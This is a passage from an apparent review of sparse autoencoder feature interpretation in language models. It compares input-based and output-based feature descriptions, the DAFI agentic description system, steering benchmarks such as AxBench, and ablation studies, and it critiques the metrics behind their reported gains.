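These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. For the output lists, Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so no more than half of that layer's features could pass. The share for Gemma-2-2B would be 50.4 per cent with cut-offs at the 25th percentile and 9.9 per cent with cut-offs at the 75th. The attention figures are also sensitive to the cut-offs, and they come from an artificial competition among all the features in a dictionary, whereas only a few hundred might be active at once on real text.

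The trends across layers are more robust. In the Gemma models, the share of features with a coherent output list is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again near the end. The share with a coherent input list follows nearly the same pattern, as expected with tied embeddings and similar encoder and decoder directions. In Llama, coherent input lists and coherent output lists tend to occur at different depths. The two trends cross at layer 11 of 32, where both shares are below 1 per cent.

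The difference between Gemma and Llama supports the objection to Arad and colleagues' input score. Many decoder directions in early Gemma layers project to readable tokens, but almost none in early Llama layers do. The encoder directions show that many features in those Llama layers still respond to particular tokens, and an input score based on the decoder would probably miss most of these features.

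Liu and Deng also had a language model judge whether the top five tokens of each list shared one meaning. Its answers largely agreed with the three tests (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But the researchers showed it only features that passed or failed all three tests, leaving out borderline cases. The judge also didn't see any activating text, so its agreement supports the coherence of the input lists but doesn't show that those tokens activate the features. Lee and colleagues found low input scores for direct encoder readings, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

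### What removing the features showed

Liu and Deng tested the output lists by removing features. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature with no coherent list changed the logit of the same token by only 0.02 to 0.13.

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers measured how both removals affected the token that the first feature was supposed to promote. There was no reason to expect an unrelated feature to affect that token much. The researchers also made a fairer comparison by measuring the change in the whole next-token distribution, and removing the features with coherent lists again had much larger effects.

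The vectors removed for the two features in a pair may still have differed in length. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the features' decoder directions to within 5 per cent, but the length of a removed vector also depends on the feature's activation. They used the prompt that activated the first feature most strongly, whereas the comparison feature only had to be active at the same position. If the activations were 50 and 5, the first vector would be about ten times as long as the second. The experiment shows that features with coherent lists affect the predicted tokens, but it can't show how much of their advantage is due to coherence.

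They tested the attention classes in a similar way. In 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing its comparison feature did. For key hubs, the figure was 88 to 98 per cent, but the typical change in attention from later positions was less than a third of a percentage point. The prompts again favoured the features under test.

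Removing a feature tests only its decoder side, because it removes what the feature adds to the residual stream but gives no evidence about what activated the feature. Liu and Deng therefore treat the input lists as structural predictions that their interventions do not confirm. The obvious test would be to put the listed tokens into prompts and record whether the feature activates.

### What a disagreement can mean

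When a feature's activating tokens and promoted tokens differ, the model may be computing one from the other. For example, Geva and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to "owing in large" and promotes "part". The neuron completes the phrase, so the difference is not a flaw in the neuron or its description. With an SAE feature, the computation may happen elsewhere. The "primary" feature seems to represent a word the model has read, and later layers turn it into a prediction of "school". Replacing the SAE with a transcoder, or tracing the effect through those layers, could help identify where the change happens.

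A feature may also have an intermediate role and lack characteristic input tokens, output tokens, or both. This plausibly explains some features in the middle layers, where both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low. Liu and Deng found that attention involvement peaks in the middle of the model, and that in Gemma, features without coherent token lists tend to be more involved than features with them. The informative experiment for such a feature is to remove it and measure the change in attention or in later features, because its effect on the next token may be small or vary between texts.

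The low scores may also come from the measurement itself. A list of 20 tokens can omit the relevant one, an exact match can miss a synonym, and a direct projection leaves out the effects of later layers. One would expect the last problem alone to produce low scores in the middle layers, because they are far from both the embedding and the unembedding. Lee and colleagues' output scores for features far from the output rose when they included the later layers, so this problem accounts for part of the pattern.

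These explanations imply different results, so researchers can test them on individual features. If the list was too short, extending it from 20 tokens to 100 should recover the missing word. If the projection was inaccurate, "school" should appear among the tokens whose logits rise when the "primary" feature is amplified in ordinary text. If the feature completes a phrase, removing it should lower the probability of "school" after "primary" and have little effect on "school" elsewhere.

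## Describing a feature by its inputs and its outputs together

The invented feature that responds to "deal" and promotes "war" resembles a real one described by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The real feature is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and it pushes the model's output towards war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

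They compared descriptions based on a feature's activating examples, its vocabulary projection, token change, and combinations of these. They tested each description separately against the feature's inputs and its outputs.

### A separate test for each end

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that have nothing to do with it. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence and average the values for each group. The description passes if

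$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}} .$$

This is a lenient test. If the feature reaches an activation of 10 on one of the five relevant sentences and does not activate on the other nine sentences, the averages are 2 and 0 and the description passes. An overly broad description can also pass, because the neutral sentences are unrelated to it. But if the feature does not activate on any of the ten sentences, both averages are zero and the description fails. A useless description therefore scores well below 50 per cent on most features.

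For the output test, they clamp the feature while the model continues three neutral openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. Four clamp values per opening give 12 texts. They produce two more sets of 12 the same way from two randomly chosen features. Gemini then picks which of the three sets best matches the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

They choose clamp values that change the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5, with one positive and one negative value for each divergence. Half of the texts therefore come from negative clamps, although many SAE features can never have a negative activation. For a feature described as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, the positive clamps produced text about epidemics and a "migration crisis", while the negative clamps produced remarks about films and software. Half of what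 the judge reads may therefore be irrelevant to the description, which makes the test noisier.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested stronger clamping on 800 features by doubling the target divergences. The scores were similar, but the generated text was worse. For example, a purchasing feature made the model keep repeating "purchase". A judge can easily match such text to a description, but the text shows little about the feature's effect at ordinary strength.

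Gemini is also instructed to look for both the literal words of the description and its themes. This favours descriptions based on token lists, which are likely to name the words that the clamped model repeats. As a check on Gemini, three graduate students did the same matching task on 100 features. Gemini did better and passed a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. Six students also rated descriptions of 100 features directly. Their ratings followed the same overall pattern as the automatic tests, although descriptions based on projection did slightly worse on outputs than expected.

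### Which evidence works best

The study covered 10,720 features: 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 1,440 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the new descriptions. Most of the descriptions based on activating examples were existing ones from Neuronpedia.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for Gemma-2. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

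| Evidence for the description | Residual-stream SAEs: input test | Residual-stream SAEs: output test | MLP SAEs: input test | MLP SAEs: output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| Projection and token change | 53.1 | 63.0 | 24.3 | 46.6 |
| All three, raw evidence joined | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
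| All three, finished descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

Among single methods, activating examples best described features' inputs, and the two output methods best described their outputs. For the MLP features, the judge scored only 35.1 per cent with descriptions based on activating examples, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually. But they set the clamps to change the next-token distribution by the same amount for every feature, so the size of the effect can't be the whole explanation. It may also be harder to recognise a theme in the changes.

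They report that output methods beat activating examples on the output test for every model and feature type, but their figures show a less consistent advantage. On Llama-3.1's residual-stream features, activating examples scored 71.8 per cent, about the same as token change (72.0) and well above projection (64.2). On GPT-2's residual-stream features, all three methods scored between 42.8 and 44.1 per cent. Output methods have a clear advantage on Gemma-2, but it may not extend to other models.

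Combining evidence usually helped on both tests, except for the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For those neurons, the best input descriptions came from a more elaborate version of the activating-example method, which generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. Projection alone gave the best output descriptions, at 45.8 per cent.

Evidence about outputs improved the input test by 10 points on Gemma-2's residual-stream features, though it is less obvious why. EleutherAI had found no significant gain from showing its explainer the promoted tokens. The difference may arise because a longer list of words gives Gemini more chances to include one that activates the feature, and a single hit is often enough to pass. In Gemma-2, which has tied embeddings, the projected tokens may also include words that the feature detects. Part of the gain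 could come from the wording of the new prompt, since the baseline descriptions came from Neuronpedia. Using the new prompt with activating examples alone would show how much the output evidence contributed.

### Joining evidence or joining descriptions

The last two rows of the table use the same three sources but combine them at different stages. To join raw evidence, the researchers give GPT-4o mini the feature's top five activating sentences under an input heading and the token lists under an output heading. GPT-4o mini then writes one or two sentences about what triggers the feature and what the feature does. To join finished descriptions, the researchers have GPT-4o mini describe each kind of evidence separately, and then they concatenate the descriptions.

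Joining raw evidence did much better on the input test, especially for MLP features (55.7 per cent against 31.6). On the output test, the joined descriptions scored one or two points higher, a difference within the margin of error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the format is responsible, because a more detailed description helps Gemini write at least one activating sentence, while a concise one is easier to match to a set of texts.

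Another likely reason is that a description written from labelled evidence distinguishes the feature's trigger from its effect. If the joined description for the business feature reads "financial competition; war and conflict", Gemini may write five sentences about battles, none of which activates the feature, because its instructions don't require it to cover every part of the description. On Gemma-2's MLP features, the joined descriptions scored almost exactly the average of the three separate methods (31.2 per cent), as if Gemini had picked one description at random and followed it. On the MLP features of Llama-3.1 and GPT-2, they scored five to seven points above that average, so this can't explain everything. The output test penalises such mixtures less, because the judge can choose the right set by matching any part of the description.

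The researchers also had a language model merge the finished descriptions into one summary, but these summaries scored worse on both tests.

### Reviving dead features

Output evidence can also suggest inputs for features that appear dead, meaning that no known input activates them. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29 per cent of features appeared dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features that appeared dead in Neuronpedia's data. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output descriptions, and the researchers assembled another 1,450 sequences from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

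The researchers revived 491 residual-stream features (62 per cent) but only 85 MLP features (9.1 per cent). For example, projection suggested that one feature in layer 23 concerned players and gameplay. A line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about badly balanced games and a night of bowling.

Gemini's natural sentences activated only 70 of the 576 revived features. For 423 of them, the successful prompt was just the marker that opens a text and a single token. These features can therefore activate, but some may still never do so in ordinary text. Some of the successes may also have been luck, since each feature had 1,600 attempts. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how much the output lists helped.

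A more recent method searches for activating tokens without using output evidence. *From Input to Output* describes a scan that places nearly every token in Gemma-2's vocabulary after the opening marker and records which features activate. One scan covers all features and takes about 512,000 token positions, compared with 4.7 million for the corpus behind Neuronpedia's examples.

However, the scan can miss features that need more context. One feature in layer 18 was silent on all 255,994 tokens in that position. When the researchers put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "flawless", "soundness" and "reassurance". This feature may respond to a good quality that the sentence is about to set aside, which a list of isolated tokens could not show.

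### DAFI

The same researchers built a system called DAFI, short for Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation, in which a language model tests its descriptions of a feature with experiments and revises those that fail. DAFI writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two relate, which is called the functional description. For the cat feature mentioned earlier, the functional description would be that text about cats makes the model's wording more affectionate.

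The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses activating examples or a vocabulary scan to describe the feature's inputs, then writes sentences to test that description. The system then amplifies the feature in text that already activates it, usually at the token where it is strongest, and records the 30 logits that rise most and the 30 that fall most. For the business feature, DAFI would measure the effect in a sentence about trade or bidding, where "war" is a plausible continuation, instead of clamping the feature after "I think". The language model then describes the logit changes and writes the functional description.

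Each description has its own score. The input score combines the share of relevant sentences that activate the feature (Act) with the share of closely related but excluded sentences that do not (Bnd):

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\,\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}} .$$

A description passes only if both shares are at least 0.8. The excluded sentences are near misses, so this test can catch broad descriptions that would pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, which uses unrelated sentences.

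For the output score, a judge marks which of the recorded tokens fit the output description. The score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{total rise of the fitting tokens} - \text{total fall of the fitting tokens}}{\text{total rise of all recorded tokens}},$$

and it must be at least 0.5. Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises the logits of "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "purple" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" covers 7 of the 8 points of increase and scores 0.875. "Adjectives for animals" covers the same 7 points but also fits "fierce", so it scores $(7 - 2)/8$, or 0.625.

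The judge also rates the functional description from 1 to 5 by how well both the input and output evidence support it, and a score of 4 or higher passes.

When a description fails, DAFI changes as little as possible and repeats only the affected steps. It might narrow an input description if the sentences written from it don't activate the feature, or add exclusions if near misses activate it. If the output description is weak, it can rewrite it, consider more tokens or try different prompts. It continues for up to ten rounds and keeps the best complete set of three descriptions.

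DAFI's first description of one feature in layer 18 failed every test because it mixed the idea of adding something with words for extras and supplements. After five rounds, the description covered words for adding in several languages, along with "append" and "bolt on", and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". This version passed all three tests.

DAFI also saves successful repairs as written advice for later features. On 50 held-out features from Gemma-2 2B, the share that passed all three tests rose from 58 to 92 per cent as DAFI accumulated advice from 120 other features. Most of the improvement came from the first 20. The average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. The advice also raised the average output score on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 41.7 to 49.0 per cent.

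### How much the revisions improve the descriptions

The researchers compared DAFI with *SAGE*, which describes only inputs, and with token change, which describes only outputs. They also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same task under two conditions, a limited budget and an unlimited one. Claude Code and DAFI both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as their language model.

| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens used per feature |
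|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, unlimited budget | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

DAFI got good results at a much lower cost than the coding agent, which went over even its limited budget because it always completed at least one round. But DAFI used over 150 times as many tokens per feature as the token change method.

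Most of DAFI's advantage on outputs comes from repeated revision. In a larger set of 250 features, its first attempts had an average output score of 32.5 per cent, not far above the score for token change. Revision raised the average to 69.5 per cent and the share of features that passed all three tests from 8 to 80 per cent. DAFI revises its descriptions to improve the same scores that the comparison reports, while token change gets one attempt and no feedback. DAFI can also change the prompts on which it measures a feature's effect, so a description may start to pass because the experiment has changed. Testing the final descriptions on prompts not used in the revisions would show how much of the improvement carries over.

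A high input score doesn't guarantee a complete description either. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for another layer-18 feature mostly showed the English word "the". DAFI's vocabulary scan found that the feature responds more broadly to expressions for "in the" in several languages, and most strongly to the token "InThe". Yet a description that mentioned only Italian forms, such as "nel" and "nella", got perfect marks on both parts of the input score. Neither part measures recall, so narrowing a description can raise its score while making it less complete.

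### Same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41 per cent of cases. In 23 per cent, the projection expressed a more general concept than the activating examples, and in another 23 per cent, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. They saw no clear relation in the remaining 13 per cent.

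*From Input to Output* applies a similar classification to 215 of the 250 features in DAFI's set. All 215 had input and output descriptions that had passed. A language model assigned the classes and the researchers reviewed them.

| Relation | Share | What activates the example feature | What the feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | construction materials | masonry terms such as "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" |
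| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | destinations such as "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British usage such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The larger share of mismatches in DAFI's set may be partly due to differences in method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took their output descriptions from projection, which often repeats a feature's inputs in early layers, whereas DAFI measured changes in the logits. The samples also differ, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues included both MLP and residual-stream features.

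Equivalent features are also hard to distinguish from shifts. A feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" counts as a shift, although the relation looks much like the one between construction materials and "mortar". The classifier is instructed to label direct continuations of a phrase as equivalent, so a feature that responds to "Eiffel" and promotes "Tower" would probably count as equivalent, despite the difference in meaning. Yet the researchers list a feature that responds to "get it right" and promotes "first" and "attempt" as a shift. When two of them independently labelled 40 features, they agreed on the relation for only 70 per cent. The 63.7 per cent figure for shifts could therefore change considerably with a different classifier or stricter definitions.

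The number of breaks depends on the functional score. Of the 250 features, 215 passed the input and output tests and 200 passed all three tests, so 15 failed only the functional test. The 7.0 per cent classed as breaks also amount to 15 features. The classifier had access to the functional scores, so these may well be the same features. If so, the share of breaks is the functional test's failure rate among features that passed the other two tests.

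### Two facts and the link between them

A description can pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests without explaining how a feature's inputs lead to its outputs. Their prompt for combining raw evidence lets the explainer mention a relation if it finds one and otherwise state both sides. One of the prompt's examples describes a neuron that detects verbs ending in "ing" and then promotes words for movement or direction. Both halves may be correct, but the description doesn't explain why one should follow from the other. For the business feature, Gemini would write sentences about business for the input test, and the judge would look for war in the continuations of openings such as "I think" for the output test. Neither test checks whether the feature makes "war" more likely after "trade".

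DAFI is an improvement in this respect because it amplifies features in text that activates them. But its functional descriptions mostly name an association. For a feature that responds to currency terms and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", the description is that currency cues evoke related countries. This summarises both lists without identifying which later layers respond to the feature, or whether the countries would be just as likely without it. DAFI's prompt forbids the language model from proposing an intermediate mechanism that it has not observed, which is sensible but limits the description to what the evidence about inputs and outputs supports.

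The functional score therefore measures how plausible the connection is. When the researchers replaced the judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it made the same pass-or-fail decision on 80.4 per cent of functional descriptions and 87.1 per cent of output descriptions. The two researchers who labelled the 40 features also rated how plausible the functional descriptions were, without seeing the scores, and agreed with the original judge in 95.0 and 92.5 per cent of cases. This shows that people and language models judge plausibility in much the same way. They could all accept a connection between tourism and "Malibu" because the words are associated, whatever the model being studied computes.

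To test whether the descriptions help people choose features for steering, the researchers took 500 pairs of a concept and a Gemma-2 2B feature from AxBench, a steering benchmark. A language model then used DAFI's descriptions and scores to judge which features would steer well. Averaged over different numbers of retained pairs, this selection raised the steering score by 23.2 per cent compared with no selection. It did 30.5 per cent better than selection by Arad and colleagues' output score, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no selection. Arad and colleagues had found a clear benefit on the larger Gemma-2 9B, with a different judge and different steering strengths, so their method may not transfer to this setting. The experiment supports DAFI's descriptions as a whole, but it doesn't show that the functional descriptions were useful, because the language model could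 have relied mainly on the output descriptions.

Some features may not have a stable output to describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that few SAE features have a consistent effect along a single direction. They distinguish value-like features, which relate to fixed information such as factual attributes, from pointer-like features, which relate to context-dependent operations. Value-like features more often have structured effects, though usually in several directions, while the effects of pointer-like features are mostly diffuse.

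Suppose a feature makes the model repeat the most recent name in a text. It would promote "Maria" in one passage and "Tokyo" in another, so "repeats the most recent name" would describe it exactly, but no fixed list of promoted words would. DAFI could miss this if it tested the feature on similar prompts, and if it tested varied prompts, the output description might fail. The relation counts exclude features that fail the output test, so the shares for equivalent, shift and break may poorly reflect features that mainly carry out an operation.

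## Testing the link by amplifying and removing features

When researchers say that a feature leads to a token, they may mean that amplifying the feature is enough to produce the token, or that the model needs the feature to produce it. They test the first claim by steering (amplifying the feature) and the second by ablation (removing it). A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, amplifying the business feature might make the model write about war after "I think", even if removing it leaves "war" just as likely after "trade".

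For a feature with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, steering changes the residual stream $h$ to $h + s\,d$, where the researcher chooses the strength $s$, and ablation changes it to $h - a\,d$. Researchers can steer on any text, including text that never activates the feature, so steering shows how the later layers can respond to the direction. Ablation changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it shows only what the feature contributed on the texts that activate it.

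Suppose the three-token model has two features instead of one, and each writes $(0, 1, 0)$ with activation 2. Together they change the stream from $(3, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 4, 1)$.

| Active features | Logit of "war" | Probability of "war" |
|---|---|---|
| both | 8 | 99% |
| either one | 4 | 71% |
| neither | 0 | 4% |

The model needs only one of the two features to make "war" the most likely token. Removing either one leaves the top token unchanged but halves its logit, so the result of the ablation depends on whether we measure the top token or its logit.

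### Filtering features before steering

Arad and colleagues' output score measures how far amplifying a feature raises a token from the feature's own projected list. To test whether the score predicts good steering, they steered Gemma-2 on 50 neutral openings, generated up to 20 tokens after each, and counted the tokens that were on the list. They chose a steering strength for each feature by weighing this count against perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model.

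Without a filter, the texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. The filter removes many early-layer features, but it also raised the average among later-layer features alone, which was about 0.8 without the filter.

This test is partly circular. The output score and the count both use the same 20 tokens, and both come from amplifying the feature. AxBench, the steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is more independent because each feature comes with a concept in words. The model answers ordinary instructions while researchers steer it towards the concept, and a language model rates the text from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), fluency ($f$) and relevance to the instruction ($i$). The overall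 score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/i},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Arad and colleagues used 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it. The table compares their scores with those from the original benchmark. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

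| Method | Who ran it | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
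| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement, which compares the first row with the fourth. But some of that improvement came from the rerun, before they filtered anything. At layer 20, the rerun raised the score by 0.102 and the filter raised it by another 0.253. At layer 31, the rerun contributed more than the filter, adding 0.247 compared with 0.083. The filter alone multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

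Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. They also used a different model as the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, Arad and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept, whereas Wu and colleagues used one value for all features.

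The two teams also appear to have averaged the ratings in a different order. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as computing the harmonic mean of each text's ratings and then averaging over texts. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts. Suppose one text contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Each text has a harmonic mean of zero, so the first method gives an overall score of zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.2. Averaging the ratings first never lowers the score, so it may explain some of the gain from the rerun.

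This affects the comparison with other methods, because Arad and colleagues took those methods' scores from the original benchmark. They report that filtered SAEs beat every other method that steers through internal representations at layer 31. But unfiltered SAEs already scored 0.387, close to ReFT-r1's 0.401, and nobody knows what ReFT-r1 would have scored in the rerun. The gap between filtered SAEs and prompting is too large for such differences to matter much.

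### Which concepts the filter leaves out

The filter doesn't find a better feature for a concept. It discards the concept along with its feature, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the baselines do. Arad and colleagues don't report how many remain, but their averages set a limit. If a share $q$ of the layer-20 concepts passed the filter at 0.1 and the rest had an average score of $m$, then

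$$0.293 = 0.546\,q + m\,(1 - q).$$

Since $m$ can't be negative, $q$ is at most $0.293/0.546$, or 54 per cent. If both averages come from the same scored texts, the filter removed at least 46 per cent of the concepts at layer 20. The same calculation gives at least 18 per cent at layer 31.

The filter may discard the feature for a concept that someone wants to steer towards. Counting every discarded concept as a zero would give a layer-20 score of no more than 0.293, which is no better than steering without a filter. The output score is still useful as a warning that a feature will steer badly. To show that SAEs rival the other methods, researchers would have to score those methods on the same surviving concepts, or use the output score to choose among several features for every concept.

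### Finding features with labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen changed how they matched features to concepts. They used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post that activated it, and predicted that the post had the tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common a tag is. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

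They steered Gemma-2-9B-it with these pairs at layers 17 and 32. They chose the strength for each pair on some instructions and scored it on others. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but most of the gap had closed on the concept rating alone. The layer 17 results are more convincing because the researchers had set up the method using only layer 32.

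The output score improved this selection only slightly, so features chosen only by the text that activates them often had the matching effect on the model's output. This is surprising given how much evidence shows that a feature's inputs predict its outputs poorly. One difference is that the tags test both precision and recall over many posts, while a typical label is based on a few strong activations. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so the method finds more steerable features as well as better labels.

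But Jørgensen and Hansen also used the method to choose the concepts. In AxBench, the concept is set first and the model is then steered towards it, while their procedure keeps the topics that the SAE happens to represent well. The new labels also raised the score for prompting, which suggests that they were easier, and LoRA might have gained from them as well. The results support the claim that SAEs can steer as well as LoRA on favourable concepts, but they don't show that a user could expect this for a concept chosen in advance.

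### Neighbouring features

A concept may also be spread over several features, none of which steers well alone, so many researchers steer with a set of features. They compare feature activations on texts with and without the desired behaviour, rank the features by the difference in activation, and sum the decoder directions of the top $k$.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that this ranking misses useful features. When they raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500, success usually levelled off or declined. Some sets that combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150 also beat the top 100.

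They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. One of these may rank high while another ranks low, even though their decoder directions and effects are similar. Their method goes down the ranking and adds each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. It gives less weight to neighbours that are less similar to the features already chosen.

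Liu and colleagues added the method to four existing ranking methods and tested each on two models and three tasks, such as changing the sentiment of a text. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and 17 of the gains were statistically significant. The practical benefit is modest. More importantly for the link between features and tokens, a feature can have much the same effect as its neighbours, so the effect of removing any one of them is hard to predict.

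### What changes with the steering strength

Steering a feature at one strength can support a label that fails at another strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) therefore steered features over a range of strengths and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions. They call the resulting table of conditions and strengths a steering grid.

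One of their features, from Qwen3-1.7B, was most active on statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and, at every token, added the feature's direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a coefficient.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
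| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature removed the disclaimers, which shouldn't have happened if the feature promoted them. At +500, the model instead began to write about contemplation and the nature of thought. The label correctly described when the feature was active, but not what the feature changed.

However, the text at +500 was poor. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label provides better evidence. At a coefficient of −200, nearly 90 per cent of answers passed the check. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent, as expected from the label. But the share in which the model referred to itself as "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, which the label gave no reason to expect.

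Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also applied a fixed rule for detecting such switches to 50 Qwen features. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected on inspection, and missed the disclaimer feature. They therefore give no estimate of how often labels fail in this way.

Their checks on text quality also apply to other steering research. Many researchers screen steered text only for loops and very short outputs. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three features related to philosophy of mind, the model put words such as "consciousness" and "existence" into 32 of 36 recipes and practical instructions. The usual screen flagged none of these texts, although their wording was only about a third as varied as normal and all of them failed the stricter check. A researcher who only counted philosophical words would have judged the steering successful. Perplexity may not reveal the problem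 either, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

### Removing single-token features

Researchers use ablation to check both claims about individual features and the graphs they trace for single predictions. In one of the largest such experiments, Cho, Wu and colleagues (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, 2026) removed features that each stand for one word, such as "Manhattan". They chose features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's.

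They ran each model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens. Wherever a chosen feature was active, they subtracted its contribution and measured the change in the final logit of its token. For comparison, they removed other features that had similar activations in the same SAE. They tested nearly every layer of five models, using three families of SAEs trained in different ways.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Token roughly keeps its rank |
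|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

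The fall in the logit was significant in 178 of 208 cases, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the features are causally necessary. But most of the effects are tiny. A fall of 0.005 lowers the token's odds by half a per cent. The typical effect is large only on Llama-3.1-8B, at about 31 per cent. The experiment shows that the features usually contribute to the logit, but not that they are necessary.

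It also tests a narrow kind of output. If a feature is active on "Manhattan", the test measures the logit for "Manhattan" as the next word, although the text is more likely to continue with another word, such as "Project". It doesn't measure whether the model needs the feature to predict "Project". In models with tied embeddings, subtracting a vector that resembles the embedding of "Manhattan" lowers the "Manhattan" logit almost automatically.

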